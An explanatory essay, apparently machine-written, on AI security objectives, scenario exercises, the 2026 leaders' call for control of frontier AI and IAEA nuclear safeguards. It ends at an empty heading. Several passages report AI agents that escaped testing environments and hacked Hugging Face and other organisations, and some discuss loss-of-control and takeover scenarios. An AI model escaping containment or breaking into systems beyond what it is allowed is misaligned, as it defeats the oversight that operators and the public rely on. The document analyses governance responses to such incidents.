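# International Security Objectives and Official Scenario Exercises for Advanced AI

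## What a security objective is, and what a scenario exercise is

A security objective is an outcome that states agree to secure or prevent, stated separately from the measures they use to achieve it. Examples include keeping civilian nuclear material out of weapons and, on a broad view of security, limiting the rise in global temperature. A scenario exercise is an organised session in which officials, experts or both work through a possible future, either to describe it or to practise the decisions they would have to make. Governments have recently begun to apply both to frontier AI, which *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) defines as the most advanced and capable AI models at a given time.

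AI makes both security objectives and scenario exercises harder to use, because nobody knows what AI systems will be able to do in five years. Negotiators of a nuclear treaty, by contrast, know roughly what a bomb requires. States making commitments about AI have to word them for technology that does not exist yet, and officials planning an exercise have to choose which future to rehearse.

### Objectives, principles, measures, thresholds and red lines

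One possible security objective is that no AI system gives a small group the means to cause mass casualties. This wording is illustrative and comes from no treaty, but specialists in different fields share the concern behind it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (2024) that malicious actors could use advanced AI for mass destruction, through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear means or cyberattacks. In arms control, Shaw, Herzog and Potter argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that a laboratory's decision about whether and how to release a model can directly affect the risk from such weapons.

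An agreement could take up this one concern in several forms, which texts on AI often run together.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | A general value that guides conduct and names no result that anyone could check | AI must remain under human control |
| Security objective | An outcome that states agree to secure or prevent | No AI system gives a small group the means to cause mass casualties |
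| Measure | Something a state or company does to reach the objective | Developers test models for help with weapons before release |
| Indicator | Something measurable that shows whether states are meeting the objective | The share of untrained people who, with a model's help, complete a harmless stand-in for a weapons task |
| Threshold | A value of the indicator at which an agreed action is due | At 10 per cent, the developer withholds the model |
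| Red line | A use or behaviour of AI that states prohibit outright | Nobody may use AI to design a weapon of mass destruction |
| Verification | The means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement | Inspectors from another state repeat the test |

The 10 per cent is invented; a real figure would need evidence and a good deal of bargaining.

The principle in the table is based on a sentence in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement by 22 leaders. Few governments would object to the principle, and it would be hard to show that any of them had broken it. An objective differs from a principle because others can show when it has not been met.

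Measures are easy to mistake for objectives because officials work on them every day. *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota's report on a workshop with the Canadian government, recommends limiting AI systems that could significantly help malicious actors carry out catastrophic attacks. It also recommends that governments, where necessary, harden digital systems, limit access to the tools for synthesising biological material, and improve detection of new pathogens. Much of that list does not involve AI models. A state that promised only to test models would be committing to one means among several, and could keep its promise even if a group stole an untested model and used it.

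Unlike crossing a red line, crossing a threshold may be lawful, but it obliges somebody to act. Bengio describes an early company version. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 became the first model to move from "low" to "medium" on the firm's own scale for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, and medium was the highest level at which the firm's policy still allowed release. The required action can also be a meeting. The leaders' statement proposes an institution that would convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds, although, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* pointed out, it does not specify any thresholds.

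A red line forbids the act regardless of the numbers. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign named after the term, lists engineered pandemics among the risks that AI could escalate. But a prohibition binds only those who accept it, and a terrorist cell will not, so the objective can fail even if every signatory state complies.

### Three kinds of objective

States could write the example in three quite different ways, and the choice decides what anyone can check.

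The parties could set a tolerated level of harm. No state can eliminate the risk of an AI-assisted attack, so they would specify how much risk they accept, for example a chance below one in a thousand per year that such an attack kills more than a thousand people. Cass-Beggs and da Mota apply similar reasoning to more powerful systems. They recommend that nobody develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks) or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds it) until a legitimate process finds the global risk "tolerable". Under their approach, scientists estimate the benefits and risks of a proposed system, political institutions decide how much risk society accepts, and regulators compare the estimates with that level.

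The division is sensible, but it relies heavily on the scientists' estimate, and rare disasters leave almost no record to estimate from. The probability of a decade without an attack is about 99 per cent if the yearly chance of one is one in a thousand, and still about 90 per cent if the yearly chance is one in a hundred. Ten years without an attack would therefore give the parties little evidence of whether they were keeping their promise.

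The parties could instead name a capability that no system may have, such as the ability to guide an untrained person through every step of making a pandemic pathogen. This kind of objective is attractive because evaluators can test for a capability before anyone comes to harm. The hard part is then choosing an indicator. One candidate is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Sexton calls it a workable proxy for the frontier, but adds that definitions need to be dynamic and focus on capabilities.

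Direct measures of capability can also be hard to interpret. A well-known one is the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a system completes in half of its attempts. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes and was close to linear elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI developers than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. If negotiators required action "when the horizon grows tenfold", the strictness of the rule would depend on the starting horizon. A horizon for software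 tasks also reveals little about help with pathogens, so the example would need a different indicator.

A duty of conduct governs what states do and does not restrict the technology. In the example, a government that learns that a model has given a group such means would have to warn every other government within a day. The duty secures a warning for every country, and the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents works in a similar way. Compliance can be checked because there is a record of whether a warning was sent, and the duty does not become outdated as models improve. But the attack could still go ahead even if every party complied fully. The duty also depends on the government knowing about the danger, which for AI will often mean that a company has told it.

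An agreement can combine these. A capability limit would let states act early, and a duty to warn would still apply if the limit failed.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a coherent account of a possible future that planners use to test their plans. It is not offered as a prediction, unlike a forecast, which is a claim about what will happen, usually with a date or a probability, that events prove right or wrong. Cass-Beggs and da Mota ask readers to put likelihood aside for a while and ask of their scenarios, "What if they occurred?" They included futures in which people control a superintelligence because some companies and policy makers are aiming or hoping for this, although they think such control highly unlikely on short timelines. Planners choose a scenario set to cover the uncertainties that matter most, and the most probable future may get no special place in it.

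Probability still matters. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a five per cent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible for governments to have no plan. Their argument depends on the chance being roughly that high. A ministry with limited staff cannot prepare for every imaginable future, so someone has to judge which ones are plausible enough to spend time on.

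Both critics and admirers can read a scenario as a forecast. The best-known case is *AI 2027*, in which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues described a fast route to superintelligence. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared it with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and concluded that it dramatically overestimated how long a real research task AI can handle. This is a reasonable objection to planning around the dates in *AI 2027*, but a government might still learn something by testing its plans against the story.

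### Building a scenario and rehearsing inside one

Participants in a scenario-building exercise decide which uncertainties matter, combine them into a handful of future scenarios and list what each would mean for their country. The March 2025 Ottawa workshop behind Cass-Beggs and da Mota's report broadly followed this format, although the organisers sent out draft scenarios beforehand.

In a tabletop exercise, the organisers decide the scenario, or at least its opening, in advance. Players take roles, such as health minister or head of security at an AI company, and discuss and decide how to respond as the situation unfolds. RAND, an American research institute, has run such exercises around a White House decision in an AI crisis. The exercise produces a set of decisions and, if the organisers are careful, an after-action report, which records what the exercise showed and what should change.

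The running example would look quite different in the two settings. Scenario builders might describe a year in which anyone can download a model that is good at laboratory biology, and ask how that would affect vaccine stocks and the trade in laboratory equipment. Tabletop players would learn at nine in the morning that police in a rented flat have found a half-finished culture and a long exchange with a chatbot. They would have until noon to decide whether to tell other governments and order the company to switch the model off.

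A tabletop exercise records how one group of players responded to one scenario. Other players might have chosen differently, and the script limits what can go wrong, so neither exercise provides evidence about how likely these events are.

### How objectives and exercises depend on each other

An exercise without an objective can easily end with participants agreeing only that the situation was serious. An objective lets the organisers test whether the small group got the means and which decision determined the outcome.

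The organisers can also test the same objective in very different futures. The running example covers only part of what Bengio worries about. He also lists threats to democratic processes, to the rule of law if whoever controls the first superintelligence can overpower everyone else, and to humanity if people lose control of AI. In a scenario where an uncontrollable superintelligence acts on its own, states could fully meet the objective and still face the worst outcome, because no small group is involved. Bengio warns that addressing one of these threats while neglecting the others could be a monumental mistake. He thinks racing to build AGI before an adversary does could greatly increase the risk to democracy and the risk of losing control.

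Playing out a scenario also exposes loose wording in an objective. Suppose the six people in the rented flat used a stolen model, a textbook and a firm that makes genetic material to order, and the police arrived before anyone fell ill. The wording might leave it unclear whether an AI system gave them the means or only saved them a few months, whether sixty people would still be a small group, and whether the objective can fail without casualties. One player may insist that it has failed and that every government must be told, while another sees a successful police operation and no international matter. Diplomats can leave such ambiguities in a text for years because nobody makes them resolve them, but players with a noon deadline have to choose a reading, which shows the drafters which words to fix.

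An objective can also be clear but unworkable. If the threshold is 10 per cent of untrained people completing the stand-in task, and the test takes three weeks, the players will have to decide long before they have the result. The drafters would then need a faster indicator, or a rule for acting without one.

### Why governments took this up in 2026

Governments were under pressure in 2026 because AI capabilities were growing rapidly and experts could not agree on what was coming. AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) had also entered outside computer systems without permission, as the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) records. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and reported on 5 November that the company's scores on its own index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as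 before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR cautioned that the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, with people still central to the work. Forecasters interpret such figures very differently. Kokotajlo now expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, in 2027, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports. In *Quickly,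 There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi gives a somewhat less than 50 per cent chance of superintelligence able to fully automate AI research in 2027, and notes that forecasters are often predicting dates for different milestones. Naam sees the gap between the fast forecasts and real work inside companies growing by the month. A government that cannot tell which forecaster is right has good reason to prepare for more than one outcome.

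### Four questions for every case

Agreements on nuclear material, global temperature and AI look very unlike each other, but the same four questions apply to them all.

A security objective is the outcome the parties set out to secure. Some texts contain only principles and measures, so a reader has to infer the objective or conclude that the parties never settled on one.

AI capabilities may become harder to measure over time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. If negotiators tie a threshold to today's tests, those tests may be useless by the time the agreement takes effect.

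Bengio credits past nuclear treaties to procedures for verifying them. In 2024 he saw no reliable equivalent for AI, though he thought that controls built into chips and bottlenecks in the chip supply chain might make one possible. METR carried out its check at Anthropic by invitation. Infobae reports that Anthropic had the right to censor non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. According to Mother Jones, the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research. The public therefore has to take METR's judgement largely on trust, which a rival state would be unlikely to do.

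A security objective can fail because a party broke its word or because harm occurred even though every party complied, and the two cases need different remedies. For an agreement between states, it also matters who had to respond to early warning signs, how quickly, and whether they did. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, OpenAI has conceded that warning signs in the weeks before its agents broke into another company could have triggered an earlier response.

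## The September 2026 leaders' call and the declarations before it

On 21 September 2026, on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly in New York, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Støre told the Norwegian outlet VG that they were responding to concerns voiced by people at AI companies, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The call is about 250 words long and is not binding.

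### What the leaders ask for

In the text that the President of Finland published, the leaders want companies to develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that would set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

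The leaders ask companies for "mandatory" testing, which is an odd word to use because a company can drop a test it imposes on itself. Testing becomes mandatory when a government requires it by law, and the leaders do not promise to pass such a law.

Testing before release would also have come too late to prevent the incidents that worried the leaders, because the harm happened during the tests. The leaders mention AI systems that got around testing safeguards and broke into real-world systems. OpenAI said in July that its agents had escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Preventing a repeat would take rules on how companies contain a model while they test it.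 A safety protocol could include such rules, but the leaders do not ask for them.

Their request to the UN is also cautious, asking member states only to "explore" an institution. According to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), Stubb told POLITICO that he would personally like a new UN body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear watchdog, but he left the form open to avoid putting off governments with reservations about the UN. The organisers also chose not to ask for a pause or slowdown in AI development.

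### Sorting the sentences

Most of the call consists of principles and measures.

| Passage | What it is | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control | Principle | When people would count as having lost control |
| Action on risk must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits | Close to an objective, but not about security | How to measure the gap |
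| Companies test models before release and admit independent evaluators | Measure | What a model has to pass, and who can block its release |
| Governments share reports of serious safety incidents | Measure, close to a duty of conduct | What counts as serious, and how soon to report it |
| UN members explore creating an institution | Measure | By when |
| The institution convenes states when AI systems cross capability thresholds | Threshold without a value | Which capabilities, at what level, and who reports the crossing |

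The passage about the gap between countries comes closest to an objective because it describes something others could check. Statisticians could compare access to AI across countries and see whether the gap had widened. The text describes no security outcome as precisely.

Stubb was more specific in his remarks to POLITICO, where he said he worried about biological weapons made with AI's help, cyberattacks by AI agents, and lethal uses of autonomous systems. Drafters could turn each of these into an objective. The call mentions only the cyber risk, and only when describing recent events. Leaving out the other two may well have been deliberate, since the group runs from Iceland to Kazakhstan and precise wording on weapons would probably have kept some leaders from signing.

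Suppose the signatories adopted an objective on cyberattacks, for example that no AI system enters a computer system without authorisation. It would already have been missed several times in 2026. The obvious indicator would be the yearly number of such incidents, which the shared reports could supply. But incident counts are hard to interpret. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) cites a rise in documented AI risk incidents from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024, based on data from a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. That total mixes digital security with privacy, human rights and transparency, and some of the rise must come from wider use of AI and closer press attention. A government that reported every incident would look worse than one that reported none, so the signatories would need a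 narrow definition of a serious incident and a way to find unreported ones.

The call does not name a verifier. It asks companies to give evaluators "sufficient access", which a company and an evaluator can interpret very differently. Anthropic could claim that METR's visit, described in the previous section, met the leaders' standard, although the company censored much of METR's evidence.

The call also does not specify how an evaluator's result would reach the institution or what states would do about it. In the earlier example of a 10 per cent threshold on the stand-in for a weapons task, an evaluator who measured 12 per cent would have no duty under the call to tell any government. A government that heard of the result would have no deadline for passing it on, and the body that should convene states does not exist. Even if it did and states met, they would have no agreed action to take.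 Their discussion might be worthwhile, but it could end without a decision while the company released the model.

### Who signed

Press counts of the signatories vary. The Office of the President of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) lists 22 leaders from 20 countries as of 21 September. There are more leaders than countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. InfoCom's figure of 22 countries is therefore the number of leaders. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gave 21 countries and the Commission, probably counting Finland twice. The statement is still open to other leaders, so the official figure holds only for the day of the launch.

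The United States and China did not sign. Stanciuc also lists Britain, France, Japan and India as absent, and InfoCom adds Italy and Poland. Nearly all frontier AI developers have their headquarters in countries that did not sign, so the signatories could not pass laws making testing mandatory in those developers' home countries. They could set conditions for selling AI in their own markets, which are large because the signatories include Germany, Spain, Canada and the European Commission.

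Stubb hopes that the United States and China will both join, and he believes that some safeguards would serve the interests of each. But in a speech at the UN the day after the launch, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*). The two countries were preparing their own dialogue.

France and Britain are different cases, because neither seems to have stayed away out of opposition to the content. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentions France's absence in its headline, but President Macron pressed for stronger controls on AI at the General Assembly that week. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. Both governments planned to lead their own initiatives.

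### The declarations since 2023

Governments had been issuing joint texts on advanced AI for three years by then. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU endorsed at a summit in England in November 2023, set no limits on AI. Its signatories recognised "substantial risks" from intentional misuse and from unintended problems of control, as Computer Weekly reported. The United States and China both signed the declaration, but they did not both sign the 2026 call.

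The Seoul summit in May 2024 was the first in the series to address thresholds. Sixteen companies, including one from China, promised to publish frameworks stating the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This level resembles the tolerated level of harm described in the previous section, except that each company sets its own and judges for itself whether a model has reached it. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China, announced that they would work on shared thresholds, with proposals to follow at the next summit.

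The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, did not deliver the thresholds. Its final statement (CNW, 2025) commended the Bletchley and Seoul meetings and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. According to Tech Monitor, more than 60 countries endorsed it, including China, India and France, but the United States and Britain declined. Britain cited national security and a lack of clarity about global governance. The statement covered digital divides and AI's energy consumption as well as safety, which helps explain why so many countries supported it and why it added little on catastrophic risk.

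Scientists were meanwhile writing much more specific statements. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western researchers, produced a list of red lines in Beijing in March 2024. Under one, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Another ruled out systems that substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, which is close to the running example. In Venice that September, participants called for developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems do not cross such lines, and for independent research into verification. The dialogues showed that experts from rival countries could agree on specific wording, but the participants spoke only for themselves. A government that signs the same wording has to be ready to stop its own companies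 from violating it.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* added a deadline, urging governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them operational, with robust enforcement. The campaign launched on 22 September 2025, also during a General Assembly (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025). Euronews (2025) reported that more than 200 prominent figures and 70 organisations supported it, including ten Nobel laureates and people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The campaign did not draft the red lines itself. The leaders' call, issued almost exactly a year later, contains no red lines and no deadline.

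### The 2026 summits and China's proposal

India hosted the next summit in the series in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. The first had been the AI Safety Summit and the Paris one the AI Action Summit, and the changes in name reflect how far the hosts had widened the agenda. By July, the rivalry between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, had become a separate theme. It is the subject of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for participants in a dialogue that month.

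In 2025, China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Zeng and colleagues list the proposal alongside China's Global AI Governance Initiative and an action plan, both of which combine work on safety with the promotion of industry. Their report came out of the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, and had one co-lead from the University of Cambridge and contributors from several countries. They recommend a framework centred on the UN and argue that export controls and "technological blockades" leave less room for cooperation.

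Much of this would fit the leaders' call, which also aims to work through the UN and spread the benefits of AI. One difficulty is that China already has its own candidate for an international institution. Because the call leaves the form of the institution open, Beijing could argue for its organisation, and Washington could refuse on the grounds that the result might be Chinese-led.

### Follow-up since September

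UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call the day it was launched, as Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports. UN members already had some mechanisms to build on, including a new scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

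The organisers held an online meeting on 28 October. Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026), citing the Norwegian government, reports that leaders from 31 countries took part. That figure counts attendance, so it does not mean that 11 more countries had signed. Støre said afterwards that those present agreed governments could not ignore the warnings about AI. Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* reports that experts from interested states will look at ways to make AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms. Those experts could supply the missing threshold values.

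On 9 November, Macron gathered about 50 participants by video, and the meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as signatories. The prime ministers of Britain and Japan and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion but are not on that list. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens with the principle of a shared responsibility to build AI that is safe, useful and widely available.

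The commitments that follow are more concrete than September's. Developers will disclose known risks and provide ways to shut their models down. Evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results will go into a public directory, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French communiqué includes no timetable or sanctions. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the text lacks enforcement power. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which suggests that a single verification system is still some time away.

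Britain has moved closer to the organisers without signing their text. On 12 November its AI minister and his Norwegian counterpart agreed to look for ways their countries' initiatives could reinforce each other in multilateral bodies, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. They also plan to share methods for testing advanced AI. Støre had already asked for the G20 to play a bigger role under its British presidency, so the next attempt at a wider agreement may well take place in the G20.

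### Do such texts prepare agreements or replace them?

Supporters of declarations argue that agreeing on a vocabulary helps governments negotiate faster later, and that a weak text can attract signatories who would refuse a strong one. The record offers some support. The concern shared at Bletchley led to company thresholds within seven months. The September call led within six weeks to a meeting of 31 countries that gave their experts a task. The Paris Call then covered independent evaluation and incident reporting, and leading developers signed it. France was the only one of its six signatory countries that had not already signed the September call, but a promise by the companies that build frontier AI is worth having when their home governments are absent.

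Critics think that declarations take the place of action. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that politicians are losing control of the companies, not of a technology. He says a global agreement would take years to negotiate, and the companies could carry on undisturbed in the meantime. He thinks the EU and the United States could act today by enforcing existing European legislation and the laws against computer hacking, with prison for executives or fines in the billions. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the leaders' statements but wants every country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm, and bar those that fail basic safety requirements from its market. He also wants a halt to work on AI that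 improves itself.

The history of thresholds is the best evidence for the critics. Ministers said in 2024 that they would work on shared thresholds. More than two years later, 22 leaders referred to "capability thresholds" without giving any values, and left the work to an institution that they asked others to explore. The United States and China have not come closer either. Both signed in 2023, only China signed in February 2025, and neither signed in September 2026.

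This shows only that declarations have failed to produce thresholds. To show that declarations have replaced them, the critics would need a case in which a government shelved a binding rule because it had signed a declaration, and Spielkamp does not give one. His point about existing law is strong for the summer's break-ins, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are American companies with large businesses in Europe. It is weaker for a stolen model or a developer in a country that does not enforce such laws, and those are the cases for which states would need an agreement.

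## Nuclear safeguards: an objective stated in kilograms and days

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since March 1970, lets countries without nuclear weapons run reactors and fuel plants as long as they do not use them to make a bomb. In return, those countries accept safeguards, which are checks on their nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The objective is that no civilian material is diverted to weapons. Inspectors cannot observe this directly, so the agency had to decide how much missing material would matter and how quickly it had to detect the loss.

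### From a promise to numbers

Paragraph 28 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153, defines the objective of safeguards as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and the deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection. This is narrower than the security objective, because the agency undertakes to detect diversion but has no power to stop it. The paragraph contains no figures. A group of safeguards experts worked on these for several years and submitted estimates in 1977, as Cochran recounts in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005).

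A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235), it is 25 kg of uranium-235. In an account from the early 1980s, the IAEA traced both figures to a 1967 UN report. They are larger than the critical mass, the minimum that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, because they include material unavoidably lost in manufacturing.

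The experts based the time limits on how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA's Safeguards Glossary of 2022 gives these values:

| Material at the start | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds or mixtures, such as fresh mixed-oxide fuel | The same | 1–3 weeks |
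| The same materials in irradiated fuel | The same | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These estimates are pessimistic because they assume that the state has already built the necessary plants, tested the processes and made every non-nuclear part of the bomb. Cochran, who had worked on the subject with the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, checked the shortest estimate against history. He calculated that Los Alamos made the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less.

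The agency then set detection times of the same order of magnitude as the conversion times (within a factor of three). An older edition of the Glossary, which Cochran quotes, listed the goals as one month for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. The agency also aimed for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion and a false-alarm rate below 5 per cent.

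The IAEA acknowledged that nobody could derive such goals from physics alone. If it relied only on complete inventories to meet a limit of seven to ten days, a plant would have to take one that often. A proper inventory requires stopping the process and cleaning out the equipment, which often takes longer than seven to ten days, so the plant would never produce anything. The agency therefore treated the goals as guidelines for planning inspections. A state that diverts less than 8 kg of plutonium to a weapon, such as 7 kg, has still broken its agreement.

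### Why accounting is not enough

The hardest place to apply these numbers is a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates the plutonium. Suppose that one handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. Inspectors compare the amount the books say should be there with the amount they measure, and report the difference as "material unaccounted for". If the measurements have an uncertainty of 1 per cent, the yearly balance is uncertain by

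0.01 × 8,000 kg = 80 kg,

or ten significant quantities.

Both inputs are realistic. The IAEA put measurement uncertainties at generally around 1 per cent, and Cochran gives 0.5 to 1 per cent of throughput for reprocessing plants. He also puts the plutonium content of typical spent fuel at about 1 per cent, so a plant handling 8,000 kg of plutonium a year would process about 800 tonnes of fuel, roughly the capacity of some large commercial plants. Even at 0.5 per cent, the uncertainty would be 40 kg, enough for five bombs by the agency's count.

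Suppose the 80 kg is one standard deviation of a normally distributed error. To keep false alarms at 5 per cent, inspectors would raise the alarm only when at least about 132 kg appeared to be missing. If the state had taken 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would be 6 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if it had taken nothing. The chance would reach 95 per cent only if the state had taken about 263 kg.

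More frequent measurement makes a sudden loss easier to detect. About 667 kg would pass through the plant in a month, so a measurement error of 1 per cent would be under 7 kg. On the same assumptions, inspectors who could balance the plant's material accounts every month would have roughly a one in three chance of detecting a sudden loss of 8 kg. But the state could instead take 1 kg a month and have its significant quantity in eight months.

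This is why INFCIRC/153 pairs accounting with containment and surveillance, mainly seals and cameras. They show whether anyone has moved the material, even when measurements of it are imprecise. In the early 1980s the agency's cameras photographed spent-fuel ponds at short intervals, and inspectors who reviewed the film every two to three months could spot a removal within the time limit for irradiated fuel. A seal on a container of plutonium can spare inspectors from measuring its contents again. At some larger plants, the agency also kept inspectors on site continuously. To divert 8 kg from the example plant, a state would then have to get it past the cameras and inspectors as well as hide it in the measurement error.

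The IAEA acknowledged, however, that it had no satisfactory way to calculate how much cameras and seals add to the chance of detection. It therefore could not give an overall probability of detection for a plant that used them alongside accounting. Reactors are easier because inspectors can count the fuel assemblies, and one assembly from a common type of reactor contains at most about half a significant quantity of plutonium.

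### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

The numerical goals did not help detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material, but the IAEA later acknowledged that its system had focused mainly on what states declared. Inspectors could have accounted for all the material Iraq declared without learning of its undeclared plants.

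In 1993 the agency started Programme 93+2 to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. Existing agreements allowed some of the new measures, but others needed new legal powers, so the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that accepts the protocol reports more of its nuclear-related activity and opens more places to inspectors. If inspectors find no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country, the agency can draw what the IAEA's Glossary calls a "broader conclusion" that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The agency first drew this conclusion in 1999.

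The agency also changed how it plans inspections. Analysts now map the plausible routes a state could take to obtain one significant quantity, including routes through undeclared plants. One such route starts with spent fuel from a declared store and ends with plutonium metal at a secret site. The 8 kg figure did not change, but inspectors now apply it to the whole country as well as to each plant. The protocol remains voluntary. According to the IAEA, it was in force in 136 states by about 2021, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements.

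North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, and IAEA inspectors' samples soon suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused the inspectors access to two suspected waste sites in 1993, left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Governments had more than a decade's warning before the test but failed to respond effectively. The IAEA's board can report a breach to the UN Security Council, suspend assistance and demand that the state correct the breach, but anything stronger depends on governments. The IAEA had observed in the early 1980s that states are very reluctant to specify in advance what sanctions they would impose.

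Iran poses a different problem, because inspectors can no longer account for material they had already measured. The IAEA's *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency* has been in force since May 1974, but Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency the following month. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged facilities, but at the end of 2025 they still had no access to the bombed sites and could not confirm the location of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, it would contain about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The period within which the IAEA aims to detect a diversion of such material had ended months earlier.

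None of this proves that Iran diverted anything, but the agency's board does not need proof to act under INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 19 allows it to report a state to the Security Council when it finds that the agency "is not able to verify" that there has been no diversion. A state that keeps inspectors away from the evidence can therefore still be reported.

### Are the significant quantities too high?

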